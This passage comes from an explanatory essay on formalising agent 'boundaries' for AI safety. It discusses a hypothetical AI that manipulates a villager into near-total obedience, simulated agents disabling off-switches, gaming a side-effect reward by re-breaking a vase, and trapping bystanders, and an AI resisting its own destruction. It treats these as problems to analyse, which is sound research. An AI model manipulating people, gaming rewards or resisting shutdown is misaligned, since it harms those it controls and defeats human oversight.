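By this measure, even the most effective lie violates Rosa's boundary less than a faulty implant does, because the lie reaches her through her senses. This is a serious gap for an AI system that deals with people mostly by talking to them. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Lakin, 2023) counts taking control of someone's mind as a violation of their informational boundary, but the formula would register it only if it bypassed the senses. One reader of that post replied that it doesn't help much to know that attackers can reach you only through your senses. The reader suggested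 that a person surrounded by a superintelligence that didn't filter what reached them might have to stop taking in information for a very long time.

Critch does want to rule out some influence through the senses, and writes in a later post that an AI system must not interfere with people's perceptions in a way that leaves them less able to decide for themselves whether to correct it. The decision rule gives one way to make this more precise. If months of propaganda change Rosa so much that her old rule no longer predicts what she does, the propaganda has damaged something that matters under the definition.

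This solves only part of the problem. A good education also changes how people decide, so a test that treated every such change as a violation would count good teaching as one, along with propaganda. A test that allowed these changes would still miss ordinary lies, because an accurate rule for how a trusting person decides already includes how they respond to a liar. Distinguishing education from manipulation requires a further standard, such as whether Rosa would still accept the influence if she knew how it worked, and neither formula includes one.

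### Crossing a boundary without violating it

Living things sometimes open their boundaries to each other. Critch imagines two paramecia, Alex and Bailey. Alex's decision rule leads Alex to open up and exchange DNA. If Alex does this in a way that lets Bailey's decision rule keep working, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. If Alex instead pierces Bailey's membrane, the same DNA may end up in the same place, but this violates Bailey's boundary because Bailey's decision rule had no part in it.

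Infiltration alone can't define a violation, because it can be high even when there is no violation. Lakin's second post defines a violation as infiltration across a person's Markov blanket, which would make a surgeon's incision a violation even if the patient had asked for it. The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, uses surgery to explain why a theory of boundaries needs protocols for opening them. Without such protocols, an overzealous protector could stop a surgeon from removing a cancer that the patient wants removed. Davidad doesn't yet see how to write these protocols mathematically. Lakin also notes that consent isn't always enough. A patient who agreed only because the surgeon lied raises the same problem as persuasion.

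Critch conjectures that respect for boundaries emerges naturally among living things that have to get along. It might be a Schelling point, a solution that people settle on without discussing it because it stands out, such as meeting under the station clock. Creatures could agree to respect boundaries whatever their tastes, because anyone can in principle detect a boundary by measuring information. Critch calls this speculation but thinks there is a theorem to find. Critch also cites the Belmont Report, a US statement of ethics for research on people, as a case where a powerful institution, science, has accepted a duty to respect human autonomy.

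Being able to detect a boundary doesn't give an agent a reason to respect it. A tick detects a dog's skin and bites through it. The Belmont Report is also less encouraging than it looks, because governments and universities enforce it on scientists, who are people themselves and can become research subjects too. The conjecture seems most plausible for creatures of roughly equal strength that expect to meet again. Those conditions might not hold between a very powerful AI system and people.

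### A part in a safety plan

Davidad gave boundaries a practical job in a plan for AI with a mathematical guarantee of safety, which he called the Open Agency Architecture. As the extracts in Lakin's compilation describe it, the main steps are:

1. People build a formal model of the world and, with help from language models, express in its terms what must not happen.
2. Developers keep a superintelligent system in a box and ask it only for plans that carry out limited tasks over a limited time.
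3. They use a plan only if they can verify that it meets the safety criteria, which include not violating people's boundaries.

The plan depends on what davidad calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. It says that people can identify a set of quantities they understand, that keeping them all close to zero would make a catastrophe very unlikely, and that doing so is feasible. Boundary violations are davidad's leading candidates for the set. One attraction is that the system wouldn't need to be taught much about ethics. It would have to prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, which come from outside a person's boundary, but probably not deaths from cancer, which develops inside it.

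In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a written conversation with Lakin, davidad lists three prohibitions to formalise: doing harm, disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding people from cooperation. Formalising the third might involve using boundaries to identify the humans in a model of the world, then treating them as players whose choices count. Otherwise, an AI system that could predict people very accurately might treat them as part of the environment. Davidad agrees that boundaries wouldn't cover everything and that clean air and water, for example, would probably need their own rules.

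The computer scientist Mark Miller uses the idea of a boundary differently. He works on security systems in which a program can read or change something only if it has permission, and he sees AI safety as mainly a problem of unequal power that good security can address. Permissions are easier to check than infiltration, because an engineer can look them up without measuring any probabilities. But permissions govern access to machines, and a chatbot doesn't need one to lie to someone reading its messages.

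Critch uses boundaries to describe the limits of a job. An electrician may change the wiring in your house because you agreed to it, but may not rig your thermostat to send emails from your account, even though that also involves only electrical equipment. An AI system with a goal should likewise have a scope that limits what it affects and how. Critch also describes an AI system that accepts correction as one that opens its own boundary to the people correcting it. On this view, a shop agent should stay out of its customers' private accounts but let an engineer access its own memory.

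### Finding the boundary

A system that protects people's boundaries must first find them, and neither formula gives a procedure for doing so. Lakin suggested searching for cause and effect in data about the world. Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised agent discovery*, wrote a program that looks for agents in unlabelled data. It discards variables that hardly change, groups the others by how much information they share, and tests whether each group has a boundary that leaks no more than a chosen amount. If the tests fail, it tries again with fewer groups. It then sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and interior.

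In simulations, the program quickly merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted. It also treated separate solar panels as a single agent if they all responded to sunlight in the same way. If a program protecting people made such mistakes, it might treat a couple who share a kitchen and talk all day as one agent, and it would then have no boundary between them to defend if one hurt the other. Zarncke says the method can't yet find agents in real-world data. It also needs a way to follow agents that move, the difficulty raised in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*.

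Infiltration is also hard to measure for people, because its formula includes $V$, the interior. To calculate it exactly for Rosa, a protector would need to know what she is thinking, and getting that information without her telling anyone would itself be exfiltration. Zarncke notes that we can't look inside humans, and that agents may have reasons not to want transparency. A practical system would have to rely on rougher signs, such as whether anything has broken the skin.

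Even a perfect search would find too many boundaries, because bacteria and tumour cells also have membranes, and the formula treats chemotherapy much like any other poison. Davidad means the boundaries of beings whose welfare matters, mainly humans and to some degree animals, plants, nations and institutions. Deciding which beings count is a moral choice that someone has to make before measuring anything.

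### Leaks and omissions

No real boundary is completely sealed. Lakin points out that viruses in the air can affect people in ways they can't prevent, and that brain waves spread slightly beyond the head. A perfect seal would also be bad for an agent. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) treats the separation between inside and outside as a matter of degree, and argues that where the separation is complete, the inside can't infer anything about the outside.

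A rule against violations needs a threshold. A reader of the conversation with davidad asked how much of a toxin one person can give another before it counts as a violation, since everyone breathes out carbon dioxide and some people serve alcohol. Bits are a poor unit for setting the threshold. A poison that either kills or doesn't can produce at most about one bit of infiltration, while a harmless gas that changes someone's heart rate by varying amounts could produce more.

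Some serious harms involve no infiltration. A critic of Lakin's compilation imagined AI systems that run the whole economy until people have forgotten how to, and then stop. People starve, although nothing has crossed anyone's skin. Lakin answered that if the systems had promised to support people, stopping would be a kind of theft. This answer works only if someone had secured that promise, and it relies on property and contracts, which the definition was meant to avoid. The critic also mentioned killing Hitler in 1940, a clear violation that most people would defend. Lakin considered a rule that minimises the total number of violations, but was uneasy about how close it was to utilitarianism.

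### The case for interventions

Infiltration has the same weakness as the measure that gave zero to an orchestrator whose orders never varied. Suppose the hacker stops tossing a coin and sends "boots" every morning, and the signal always works. Infiltration falls from 1 bit to zero because the signal and Rosa's choice no longer vary. The hacker controls the decision as completely as before, but a protector that watched only infiltration would conclude that the attack had ended.

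An experimenter could expose this by changing the signal to "sandals" and seeing what Rosa does, just as researchers exposed the baculovirus gene's effect by deleting the gene. Kenton and colleagues' method for finding agents, which DeepMind (2022) presented as a tool for AI safety, also relies on such interventions. Zarncke, whose program only observes, agrees that interventions would reveal causes, and remarks that people also find out whether something is an agent by prodding it to see if it evades them.

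A defender of Critch's definition could reply that $E$ covers the whole world, and that the signal would vary over a long enough history. But someone then has to decide which histories to include. If a simulated creature drifts through an empty world, almost any line around it looks like a good boundary, because nothing ever tests it. If the histories include every conceivable disaster, even a healthy animal's boundary looks weak. A model of what causes what helps, because it indicates which disturbances could actually happen. Anyone testing those disturbances on people would still have to be careful, since changing the signal in Rosa's implant violates her boundary again.

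### Work in 2025 and 2026

Most of the work on this proposal dates from 2022 to 2024, when supporters also organised two workshops. Chipmonk (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, gathers about fifty posts on the subject, but only Zarncke's is from 2025 and none is from 2026. Related research on Markov blankets and on how observers choose frames has continued, but it is mostly about where boundaries are, not how an AI system should respect them.

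*Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* (2026), a post that links to Critch's definition, argues that the wider field around it too often builds theories on other theories without stating its assumptions. A reader asked why so few researchers apply these theories to language models, now that they have them to study. Another replied that nobody can run experiments on a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet. That is true, but a definition meant to cover paramecia shouldn't need a superintelligence to be tested.

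Software is a good place to test the infiltration measure, because an engineer can read a program's interior without invading anyone's privacy. Subagent 17's memory is its interior, and its incoming and outgoing message queues are its passive and active boundaries. The engineer could write random orders straight into its memory on some days and send them through the incoming queue on others. Infiltration should be high when the orders go straight into memory and zero when they go through the queue. It should also be zero when a customer's email arrives through the queue with hidden instructions that take over the subagent, so the engineer would need another way to detect such attacks.

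## When an expanding agent meets other people's boundaries

A superintelligent stone that can talk and perceive its surroundings but can't move would control almost nothing on an empty beach. But if a tribe finds it, carries it home and comes to treat it as a holy spirit, the hunters might soon go where it suggests, and the elders might ask it to settle quarrels. The tribe would then serve as its limbs and senses. The stone could even leave some of its thinking to them, by giving a vague instruction and correctly guessing that they will work out the rest. In time it might absorb other tribes, or replace most of its people with machines that work better.

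Is the agent still only the stone, or has it grown to include the tribe? Everything the stone learns and does still passes through a narrow channel, since it can take in only so much news and speak only so many words. That seems a reason to put the boundary at its surface. But there are other narrow channels, since the tribe sees only part of its surroundings and the stone may have limited access to its own inner workings. The tribe can also make better use of the stone's channel by bringing it only the news that matters.

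The stone also changes the forest around the village, which nobody has mapped at first. It has people record where the animals live, plan the hunting so that the herds last, and plant crops in the clearings. After that the forest needs little supervision, almost like an organ, though someone has to inspect it now and then because the stone's knowledge goes out of date. We could call such a place captured territory. The school that trains young hunters, a job the stone once did itself, is a similar arrangement. The stone captures people and forest by the same means, and the control rule counts both as parts of the stone.

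Suppose the stone also follows a rule of respect, which forbids it to harm or override any agent outside its own boundary. There are three ways this rule can fail to protect anyone.

### The victim who stops counting as someone else

Mara hunts for the tribe. In spring she follows the stone's suggestions 75% of the time, as Rosa the buyer first did with the shop agent's. At the same 0.5-bit threshold, this puts her outside the stone's boundary, so the rule protects her. Over the summer the stone wears down her confidence, and by autumn she obeys 95% of the time. She is now inside the boundary, and the rule no longer protects her. If the stone sends her across thin ice to fetch a fish, the rule treats this as the stone risking a part of itself.

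If an agent is defined by what it controls, an agent that has partly taken over a person has a reason to finish, because a person it fully controls counts as part of the agent and no longer as a victim.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin describes a version of this problem that can arise without control. Lakin suggests that other agents are sovereign from your point of view only to the extent that you lack information about their internal state. If you could simulate someone's brain from a detailed scan, they would no longer look sovereign to you, and the idea of boundaries would stop making sense.

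Predicting a person's choice doesn't seem to take any control away from them. Parents often know which ice cream their child will pick, and the child still makes the choice. But knowledge detailed enough to simulate a person would be easy to turn into control. Someone with such a simulation could try a thousand sentences on it, then say to the real person only the one that gets the result they want.

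### Surrounding people without touching them

A family lives near the village and ignores the stone. Nobody owns the forest, the spring or the path to the coast. On the stone's advice, the tribe fences off the forest and then the spring, and then plants crops across the path. Nobody enters the family's hut or touches them. If they could once spend the day in any of eight places and now have only one, their empowerment over that choice has fallen from 3 bits to zero.

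A rule against crossing boundaries doesn't forbid any of this. The family drank from the spring but didn't decide what happened to it, so it was outside their control-defined boundary and the fence didn't cross that boundary. John Locke's condition on claiming land, that enough and as good must be left for others, would help the family more. But it is about what remains outside a boundary, and neither the control rule nor the rule of respect covers that.

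Yang and colleagues, whose simulated assistant helped one user and ignored a bystander, looked closely at the layouts where the bystander lost the most influence. They found four ways in which it happened:

- An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them pushed some towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the run.
- One that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap and stayed in it.
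- One that could move any box from anywhere left the bystander trapped in a corner. The user's goal never appeared there, so clearing the corner never helped the user.
- One that could freeze the bystander for three steps did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

Only the freezing looks much like a violation of someone's boundary. In the corner case, the assistant caused harm by not moving a box.

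### Two claims on one forest

Suppose a second talking stone directs a tribe on the far side of the forest, and each stone gets its way about the hunting half the time. As with the server that two agents shared, the forest is inside neither stone's boundary at a threshold of 0.5 bits, but inside both at 0.15 bits. If each stone then defends everything inside its boundary, each will see the other's hunters as something like an infection.

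The control rule can't determine which stone is right, because it only measures how far each tribe currently gets its way. If one tribe burns down the other's camp, the measurement shifts in the attacker's favour.

A person can also fall within two boundaries at once. Mara controls her own hands, so in autumn they are inside both her boundary and the stone's. Here, though, almost everyone thinks Mara's claim is the right one. An agent that counts Mara only as part of itself overlooks that she has a claim too.

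### Would an AI that included humanity protect it?

*Superintelligence Alignment Proposal* treats the same flexibility as a reason for hope. It assumes that superintelligent AI systems will end up trying to survive, because natural selection will favour the ones that do, but it holds that what they count as themselves is still open. An AI with a narrow self would treat people as tools, threats or raw material, while one whose self included all living things would look after people as it looks after itself.

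The proposal gives two reasons why the wider self might win in the long run, and calls them intuition pumps rather than proofs. The first is that an AI planning for thousands of years might keep a diverse living world as insurance, since smaller and more varied animals survived the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs. The second is that a system able to change its hardware, code and tasks might decide that its lasting core is the striving to survive, which it would then also find in people.

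The insurance argument gives an AI a reason to keep some people, or at least some living things, but much less reason to keep any particular person or to let people run their own affairs. Similarly, a farmer who grows forty kinds of potato in case of blight can still eat most of the crop. Recognizing that others strive too need not protect them either. Chess players know that their opponents want to win as much as they do, and they still try to beat them. An AI that identified with everything that strives would also have trouble choosing between the smallpox virus and the patient, because the virus strives in this minimal sense too.

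A reader objected that selection among individuals works faster than selection among groups, so humanity would be lost before any advantage of cooperation appeared. The proposal's defender replied that a superintelligence needn't wait for selection, because it could see its long-term interest and choose to identify with the group from the start. The defender thereby seems to give up the original premise, since selection doesn't decide the outcome if an AI can choose its identity against short-term pressure. If selection does decide, an AI that identifies with the group may lose to one that doesn't.

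A more basic problem is that agents replace and discard their parts. The proposal cites single cells that joined to form many-celled animals as a precedent for a wider self. But a human body discards billions of its cells every day and kills cells that malfunction. On Levin's account, a cell that goes back to pursuing its own goals is a cancer. An AI might see a person who wanted to leave its larger self in much the same way. The stone, too, could count every villager as part of its body and still replace them with machines.

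The proposal doesn't define the self by control, so its ideal AI could count people who never obey it as parts of itself. But that wouldn't protect them if the AI cared only about the whole. They would be safe if it cared about each person for that person's own sake, whether or not it called them parts. Some of the proposal's practical advice, such as training early systems on stories that treat humans as part of the AI's in-group, might still make an AI care more about people. Developers could test that without settling what counts as a self.

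### Fixing boundaries at an earlier date

The simplest way to stop the stone from absorbing Mara is to use the boundaries that existed the day before anyone found it. She was a separate person then, so she still counts as one, however obedient she becomes. Using the earlier boundaries also settles competing claims to the same thing if somebody already held it. It doesn't help the family by the spring, because nobody held the spring then, and it leaves out everyone born later.

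Boundaries also become outdated. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) encountered this problem in *Conservative Agency*, where they built simulated agents to do a task with few side effects. Penalising side effects requires a baseline to compare the world with, and they tried several.

One version compared the world with its starting state, so it counted ordinary change as damage, even the movement of a clock's hands. In one test, the agent stopped a pallet on its way to a person when it should have left the pallet alone. An agent that guarded everyone's boundaries as they stood on a certain day might similarly interfere when someone marries, sells a house or gets a pacemaker.

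Another version compared the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The agent was rewarded for saving a vase from falling off the end of a conveyor belt. It collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt so that it broke. A medical robot with this baseline would have a reason to make its cured patients ill again.

Turner and colleagues chose to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, which avoided both problems. But when an agent grows slowly, this baseline shifts with it. Suppose the stone raises Mara's obedience from 75% to 95% one percentage point at a time. No single step adds more than about 0.04 bits of control, so a rule that flagged only jumps of 0.05 bits would flag none of these steps, even though the stone's control over her rises by more than half a bit in total.

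A better version would keep the list of people fixed and let everything else about them change. It would then need another way to define each person on the list.

### Defining people by how they decide

Critch's definition of a living system can still identify Mara in these cases, because it includes a rule that describes how the system makes its decisions. If Mara is whatever carries out her decision rule, she doesn't disappear when the rule's output becomes "do what the stone says". She also doesn't disappear when someone learns the rule by scanning her brain, because knowing the rule doesn't abolish it.

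The most developed recent relative of this idea is an objective for AI systems that Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive from a list of axioms. Their AI system doesn't try to learn what a person wants. It has a model of how the person would act for each goal they might have, and measures their power as

$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^2,$$

where $C_g$ is the chance that the person would reach goal $g$ if they had it, with a discount for delay. Squaring the chances gives extra weight to goals the person can reach reliably.

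Suppose Mara might want to hunt or to fish, and ignore the delay. One stone asks her each morning which she wants and tells her where to go. She always follows its directions and gets what she wanted, so her power is $\log_2(1+1) = 1$ bit. Another stone sends her hunting every day whatever she wants. She always follows that one too, but her power is $\log_2(1+0) = 0$. The two stones therefore differ in the power they leave her, which counting how often she obeys would miss. Under this measure, the second stone's effect is a loss to Mara, whereas under the control rule it is growth of the stone.

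Measuring her power doesn't detect a stone that talks her into wanting to hunt. Her power stays at 1 bit because she could still fish if she wanted to. This is another form of the persuasion gap in Critch's measure of infiltration. If the stone has shaped her since childhood, it is hard to say what she would do if she wanted to fish, because she may never have wished for anything the stone didn't suggest.

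A spring or a forest has no decision rule, so this remedy doesn't help much with encirclement or with rival claims to land.

### Asking for consent

Consent explains why a surgeon, unlike a mugger, may cut someone. But it is a poor test when the person already does as they are told. If the stone asks Mara in autumn whether she minds, 95% of the time she will give whatever answer it seems to want.

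An outsider could test for this by having the stone recommend a plan to half the villagers and advise the other half against it, then checking whether each group's consent follows the advice it received.

Asking more than once guards against mistakes but not against domination. Heitzig and Potham worked out how many times their AI system should ask someone to confirm an order. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces a goal's value by 1%. If the system acts on the first answer, the person's chance of getting what they want, discounted for delay, is 0.89. If it needs two matching answers and starts again whenever they differ, the figure rises to 0.96, because it acts on a mistake only about once in 82 times. Requiring a third answer loses more through delay than it gains by preventing mistakes. The calculation assumes that errors are independent,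 but Mara's aren't, because they all come from the stone.

In the case of the family by the spring, it is unclear whose consent counts. Nobody owned the spring, so nobody had the standing to refuse. If everyone affected had a veto, the family would be safe, but hardly anyone could fence a field. Consent works better in the case of the two stones, where the hunters could agree to hunt on alternate days. If they can't agree, they need some other authority. A reader of the conversation between Lakin and davidad suggested that AI systems could follow the boundaries that local law protects, such as property lines. This would settle many disputes, but it would also carry over any unfairness in the law.

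### Penalising gains in power

Instead of describing other people's boundaries, a designer can limit how fast the agent's own boundary grows. Turner and colleagues' 2019 method, attainable utility preservation, does roughly this. The designer gives the agent its task and also a set of extra goals, which can be random. The agent doesn't pursue the extra goals, but it pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them:

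$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

$R(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. $Q_i$ is how well the agent could achieve extra goal $i$ from then on, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the shoe-shop agent has three extra goals, on which it could score 10, 20 and 10 if it did nothing. If it rents a hundred servers, it could score 15, 30 and 15. The total change is 20, half the original total of 40, so with $\lambda$ at 0.67 the penalty is about 0.33. The agent rents the servers only if its reward for the task exceeds the penalty. The penalty deliberately covers both gains and losses, because a penalty on losses alone would let an agent escape being switched off. An agent that does nothing would lose nearly all its abilities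 when switched off, so escaping counts as a large gain by comparison.

With five random extra goals, the full method avoided every side effect the researchers tested for in five small grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent shoved a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) scaled the method up to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die, where one random goal was enough. A thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), combined this work with a theory of why intelligent agents tend to seek power.

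The most important weakness here is that a penalty on the agent's own power can miss the power of a subagent it builds, as the post *Appendix* pointed out in 2020. A boundary defined by control is safer in this case because it would count the subagent's power as the agent's own.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds a version of the penalty into a larger design. The agent has five values, weighted so that each outranks the ones after it: deferring to people, keeping its off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. Every subagent it starts must inherit all five. To limit growth in small steps, the design keeps a running total of how much control people have lost and forbids any action that would raise the total more than doing nothing would. Designers have to set in advance how much each kind of action adds, so wearing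 down a hunter's confidence counts only if someone thought to include it. Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation stays small if the agent learns the five values accurately. The stone acts over years, but Nayebi reports that the signals for truthfulness and low impact work at the length of a chat, about 4,000 tokens, and that agents that work for hours will need richer training data.

A power penalty would slow the stone's takeover of Mara, but only because the takeover adds to the stone's abilities, as a new well would. It also misses harm from which the agent gains nothing. Yang and colleagues make a related point about this family of measures, which are based on what the agent itself could do or which states of the world remain reachable. An assistant parked on a bystander's goal may have gained no power.

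### Rewarding other people's power

The reverse approach rewards the agent for the power other people have. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) tried this with coding assistants in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They took finished programs, cut each one off at a random point, and had a language model estimate how predictable the next stretch of code was. The assistant learned to write the predictable stretch and then stop, leaving the next real decision to the programmer.

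Eighteen people tried an assistant trained to empower them and an ordinary one for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which, and 78% said they preferred the first. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the ordinary assistant, and people accepted a larger share (8.1% compared with 6.2%). In a separate test, simulated programmers using an assistant trained to empower them had a success rate 192% higher, on average, than those using assistants trained on examples in the usual way.

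All of this was done on competitive programming problems, with a single user and nothing to share, so none of the three conflicts could come up. The method also treats whatever is predictable as unimportant, which is sensible for boilerplate code. But if a programmer came to write whatever the assistant expected, they would become more predictable, and the assistant might then leave them less to decide.

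In Yang and colleagues' experiments with a bystander present, both ends of their 27% to 96% range came from assistants that could freeze the bystander. The one that tried to infer the user's goal and serve it did the most harm, and the one that raised the user's empowerment did the least. The researchers suspect that the goal-serving assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise to remove. The empowerment-raising assistant calculated the user's prospects as if the bystander moved at random, so it had already allowed for those movements.

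To fix this, they also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the earlier assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The method is harder to apply with more bystanders, because the assistant has to know what each of them is able to do.

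Heitzig and Potham's objective covers everyone and leans towards whoever has least. If $I_h$ is the power of person $h$, the total is

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to the weakest. Take $\xi = 1$, and let Mara and one neighbour have 1 bit each, so that $P = -\log_2(0.5 + 0.5) = 0$. If the stone takes Mara's only bit and gives the neighbour 10 bits, the sum becomes 1.001 and $P$ falls slightly below zero. No gain to the neighbour, however large, can make up for Mara's loss. Two neighbours can outweigh her, though, if each goes from 1 bit to 3. With $\xi$ at 10, it would take more than 1,023 neighbours.

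This is the best answer so far to the family by the spring, because their fall from 3 bits to zero would count heavily even though nobody touched them. It is still only theory, and Heitzig and Potham themselves list some awkward predictions. Their AI system would usually let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, because that would permanently end its help. The more difference its help makes, the less willing it would be to accept even a pause. A tribe that had forgotten how to hunt without the stone would find it hardest to switch off. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it might one day break down or turn hostile, which would give it a reason to keep people able to manage without it.

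The system might also give people false beliefs about each other if that would help them cooperate. Someone has to decide who counts as human, and if the stone decided, Mara could disappear again.

### How the remedies compare

| Remedy | A controlled person stops counting as someone else | Surrounding people | Two claims on one thing | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries from an earlier date | Solved for people alive then | Not solved, unless the list includes air, water and paths | Solved where someone already held it | Simulations of similar baselines, 2019 |
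| Each person's decision rule | Mostly solved, except for persuasion | Not solved | Solved for people's bodies, not for land | Theory, 2026 |
| Consent | Fails once the person is compliant | Depends on who gets a say | Solved if both sides can agree | Long use in medicine; theory for AI, 2026 |
| Penalty on gains in power | Slowed | Slowed, but misses harm that gains the agent nothing | Slows both sides without deciding between them | Simulations, 2019 and 2020; proofs, 2025 |
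| Reward for others' power | Solved if the measure is the goals people could reach, except for persuasion | Solved if it counts everyone | Shares things out between people, but doesn't say who owns them | Small user study and simulations, 2025; theory, 2026 |

A designer could combine a fixed list of people with a reward for the power of everyone on it, and each would make up for most of the other's weaknesses. Persuasion would remain a problem, because a villager who sincerely wants whatever the stone has taught her to want would satisfy both.

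### Which conflicts come from the definition

Suppose we give the stone an ordinary boundary, its own surface, and leave the rest of the story unchanged. Mara is then separate from the stone in autumn as well as in spring, so the rule of respect still covers her. She stopped counting as a victim because of how the agent was defined. The definition doesn't explain the stone's hold over her, since she obeys just as often with either boundary.

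The family living by the spring would face the same conflict under any definition of the self. A landowner whose self ends at the skin can still buy every field around a house.

Both tribes still want the forest, but neither stone can now claim to be injured by the other's hunters. They can argue over the forest as neighbours argue over a shared road. The argument would be harder to settle if each stone counted the forest as part of itself, because people don't usually bargain over parts of their own bodies.

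An agent can have a control-defined boundary and still respect other people if what it owes them doesn't depend on which side of the boundary they are on. A captain can treat the crew as part of the ship when plotting a course and still owe every sailor a place in the lifeboat. The shoe shop's agent would need two records: a list of what it controls, which would change hourly, and a list of the people it deals with, which it could not edit. Rosa would be on both. To test the second record, an engineer could run the shop in a simulation, raise a simulated Rosa's compliance from 75% to 95%, and see whether the agent still accepts her refusals.
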